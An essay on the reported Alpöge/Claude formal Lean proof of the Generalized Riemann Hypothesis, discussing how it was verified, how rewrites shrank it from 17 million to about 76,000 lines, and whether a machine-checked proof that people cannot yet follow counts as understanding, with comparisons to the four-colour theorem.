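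Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. These results include the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions.

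People know exactly what Claude and Alpöge proved and can be about as sure of it as of anything in mathematics, but they can't yet follow why it is true.

### Two meanings of proof

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede described this situation two months earlier in *After Math* (2026), when OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. *After Math* distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. A logical proof used to come with an intelligible one, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. Mathematicians mostly used formal checking to confirm arguments they already understood.

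Alpöge had many of the ideas but not all. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he intended to do his best to understand and explain the argument. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge openly said he hadn't mastered large parts of it. The code contained around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. On 23 November, Maier judged that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end.

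The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to Torres. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling the proof's ideas would take years.

Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) disagreed, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. Persiflage compares him to someone who took a book off a library shelf so that everyone could try to read it, but adds in a footnote that this makes Alpöge sound too passive. Persiflage seems right that publishing was better than waiting, because other people began explaining the proof within a day. Conrad's complaint would be stronger if the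 proof had been wrong, since experts would have wasted a great deal of time on an unreadable and unchecked argument.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Part of the proof's reputation for being incomprehensible came from a joke. Alpöge said in his announcement that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated the figure. *« C'était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that on 23 November he said he had made the figure up and apologised. He also admitted that the code was full of rubbish, adding "I bet most is unnecessary in the end" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

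Alpöge seems to have based the joke on the length of the code, since 17 million lines would fill 250,000 pages at 68 lines a page. Landymore says the written version is actually 60,000 pages long. But nobody seems to have published a document of that size, so neither number is a good measure of how much a person would have to read.

Alpöge's bet proved correct two days later, when Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same theorems in two editions, one compact and one meant to be readable. By 26 November the compact edition had passed all of Rubinstein's checks, including those by six kernels.

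| Version | Published | Length | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 20 November | about 17 million lines | The whole proof |
| Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 22 November | 265 pages | The argument, with thirteen hypotheses left unproved |
| Readable code | 25 November | about 300,000 lines | The whole proof |
| Compact code | 25 November | about 76,000 lines | The whole proof |
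| Text written with Gemini | by 30 November | 43 pages | An explanation in ordinary mathematical language |

The compact edition is about 224 times shorter than the original, and the readable one about 57 times shorter. At ten seconds a line and 40 hours a week, the original would take about 23 years to read, the readable edition 21 weeks, and the compact edition just over five weeks. Nobody could understand advanced mathematics at that speed, but the rewritten editions are short enough that a person could read them with a lot of effort.

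Formal proofs can shrink this much when they contain a lot of repetition. Suppose a program writes a separate 20-line proof of the same fact for each of 1,000 numbers, which takes 20,000 lines. One 20-line proof that covers all numbers, plus one line for each use, takes 1,020. The mathematics is the same, but a reader has one idea to learn instead of 1,000 that look different.

At least 98% of the original length therefore came from how Claude and Alpöge wrote the proof. Cutting that length did not necessarily remove 98% of the difficulty. The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one, so shortening a proof beyond a certain point can make it harder to follow. The chain of theta lifts is also just as unfamiliar in 76,000 lines as in 17 million.

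Another proof shows that line count is a poor measure of difficulty. Anthropic's Lean version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, according to SiliconANGLE, although experts had understood that proof for about thirty years. An internal research model produced the code in 11 days. Such models seem to write huge files when nobody asks them to be brief.

The written explanations are a better guide to what remains to be explained. Rubinstein wrote his with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The first draft, which was 164 pages long, appeared the day after the announcement. The second draft deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and works through the simplest case in full, but the inequality still rests on the thirteen hypotheses. The Lean code proves everything needed, so only the explanation is incomplete, but the missing part contains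 the new ideas.

A Google employee produced the 43-page text using the company's Gemini model. Lausson (2026), in *De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages*, reports that no mathematician had yet reviewed it. An explanation can read well and still describe a different argument from the one the computer checked. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof beside it. The original Riemann proof had no written version, but each new explanation of it could have the same problem. Someone who studies the 43 pages carefully may therefore learn an argument that neither a person nor a computer has checked.

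### Tao's range, and his worry

On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao listed three new AI-assisted results, from most to least "digested", in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The first, on the Euler equations for idealised fluids, had a proof that people could read. The second, on the Navier–Stokes equations, had a paper whose general strategy was clear but which still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. Tao expected that it would take some time to digest, but thought it would help to have a human author to ask.

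The difference in readability among the three results probably has a lot to do with how much work went into writing each one up. Alpöge worked on all three with AI, and they came out on the same day, so the difference can't be due simply to one coming from people and another from a machine.

Tao had expressed a more general worry in September, when he warned on Mastodon that an AI might solve the Navier–Stokes problem in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances" (Tao, 2026). He pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters have little use for the answer because their existing methods already work. The problem was valuable mainly because trying to solve it might lead people to new ideas. If an AI solves it without producing those ideas, mathematicians lose much of their reason to spend years on the problem.

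The number of results makes this worse. OpenAI released 377 in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres. If each one took a specialist two months to absorb, that month's results would take about 63 years of work. Many specialists can share the work, but the same few people may be the only ones who can read several of the hardest proofs.

### Is a verified answer enough?

The opposite view is that mathematicians can use a verified result whether or not anyone understands the proof. This is already happening. Thousands of published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need nothing beyond what Alpöge and Claude proved are now proved without that assumption, so mathematicians can rely on them without understanding theta lifts.

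Robin's inequality, for example, gives an upper limit on the sum of a whole number's divisors. It holds for every number above 5,040 if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. For 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,877. Maier reports that volunteers joined the new proof to an existing Lean proof of this connection, and the combination passed the check. This gave them a proof of Robin's inequality for every number above 5,040 without their having to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

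De Toffoli and Duede reply that an answer is not yet a solution. They cite the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of its Millennium Prize Problems and says that a proof should give understanding as well as certainty. Both sides have a point, because how much of the proof someone needs to understand depends on what they want to do next. Someone can apply the theorem knowing only its statement, but they need the ideas behind the proof if they want to extend the method to other functions, as Alpöge hopes to. AI systems might make those extensions themselves, and then mathematics could keep advancing while people understood less and less of it.

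Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has proposed a field for interpreting science made by machines. It might produce work like Rubinstein's guide and the illustrated map of the proof. The field would be easier to start in mathematics than elsewhere, because interpreters would have a fixed, correct formal proof to explain. An AI's plan for an economy or a new drug has no kernel to certify it, so people who can't follow the reasoning would have to rely on trials or on trust.

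### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have had proofs before that few people could check. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving two neighbouring countries the same colour. They drew up a long list of small arrangements of countries, then showed that every map must contain at least one of them and that none of them can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, so no map needs five.

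Anyone can follow this strategy, but people couldn't check all the cases by hand because there were well over a thousand. The Riemann proof has the opposite problem, because machines have checked every detail but people are still working out the central idea.

Later work made the four-colour proof more trustworthy but did little to explain why the theorem is true. In the 1990s another group reduced the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier finished checking a complete formal proof with a program similar to Lean. For decades, nobody found a proof short enough to check by hand. If the Riemann proof follows the same course, it might become much shorter and still contain a part that only a computer can work through. Fermat's Last Theorem is a more hopeful precedent, because experts learned its very difficult proof within a few years.

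A reader of Persiflage's blog offers a third comparison, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians wrote its proof, which fills thousands of pages, and the reader points out that nobody understands all of it. But different experts understand different parts and can answer questions about them. In November 2026, the first step of the Riemann proof still had parts that no living expert could answer questions about.

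### Why people can't follow it yet

This is a case of incomprehension, because Claude and Alpöge communicated the complete proof in a language that people can read, and people could not follow it.

Claude could probably have explained the proof, because it had written up the related result in August as an ordinary paper. Claude (2026) has about 34 pages, including an introduction, numbered sections and an appendix on how the discovery came about. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. Claude doesn't seem to have chosen to stay silent either, since Alpöge decided not to publish a written version. There is also no mismatch between the code and the proof, because the code is the proof. The code may not show much about how Claude thought of the chain of theta lifts, but the theorem doesn't depend on that.

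Much of the early difficulty in understanding the proof came from how little work had gone into presenting it. The announcement came only four days after the end of Alpöge's timeline, whereas a human author would normally spend months preparing a paper of this importance. Within another five days, other people had removed over 99% of the lines.

The proof is also hard to understand because few people know every area of number theory it uses. Even a proof written in ordinary prose takes time to read. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a different attempted proof, written without AI. Conrad had already been reading it for months.

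It is harder to tell whether there is also a limit in the system. Claude and other models helped produce the explanations so far, and none of these has yet made the main inequality clear. Two weeks is far too short to conclude that models can't explain it, let alone that people could never understand it.

A fairer test would give a group of number theorists the readable edition, the guides and unlimited questions to Claude for a year. They would then have to prove the main inequality at a blackboard without the code, and predict which parts of the argument would fail for a different family of functions. If they could do both, the proof would have been hard in the way that good new mathematics usually is. If each of them understood one part but nobody could say why the parts worked together, mathematicians would have a theorem they could use and teach but not explain.
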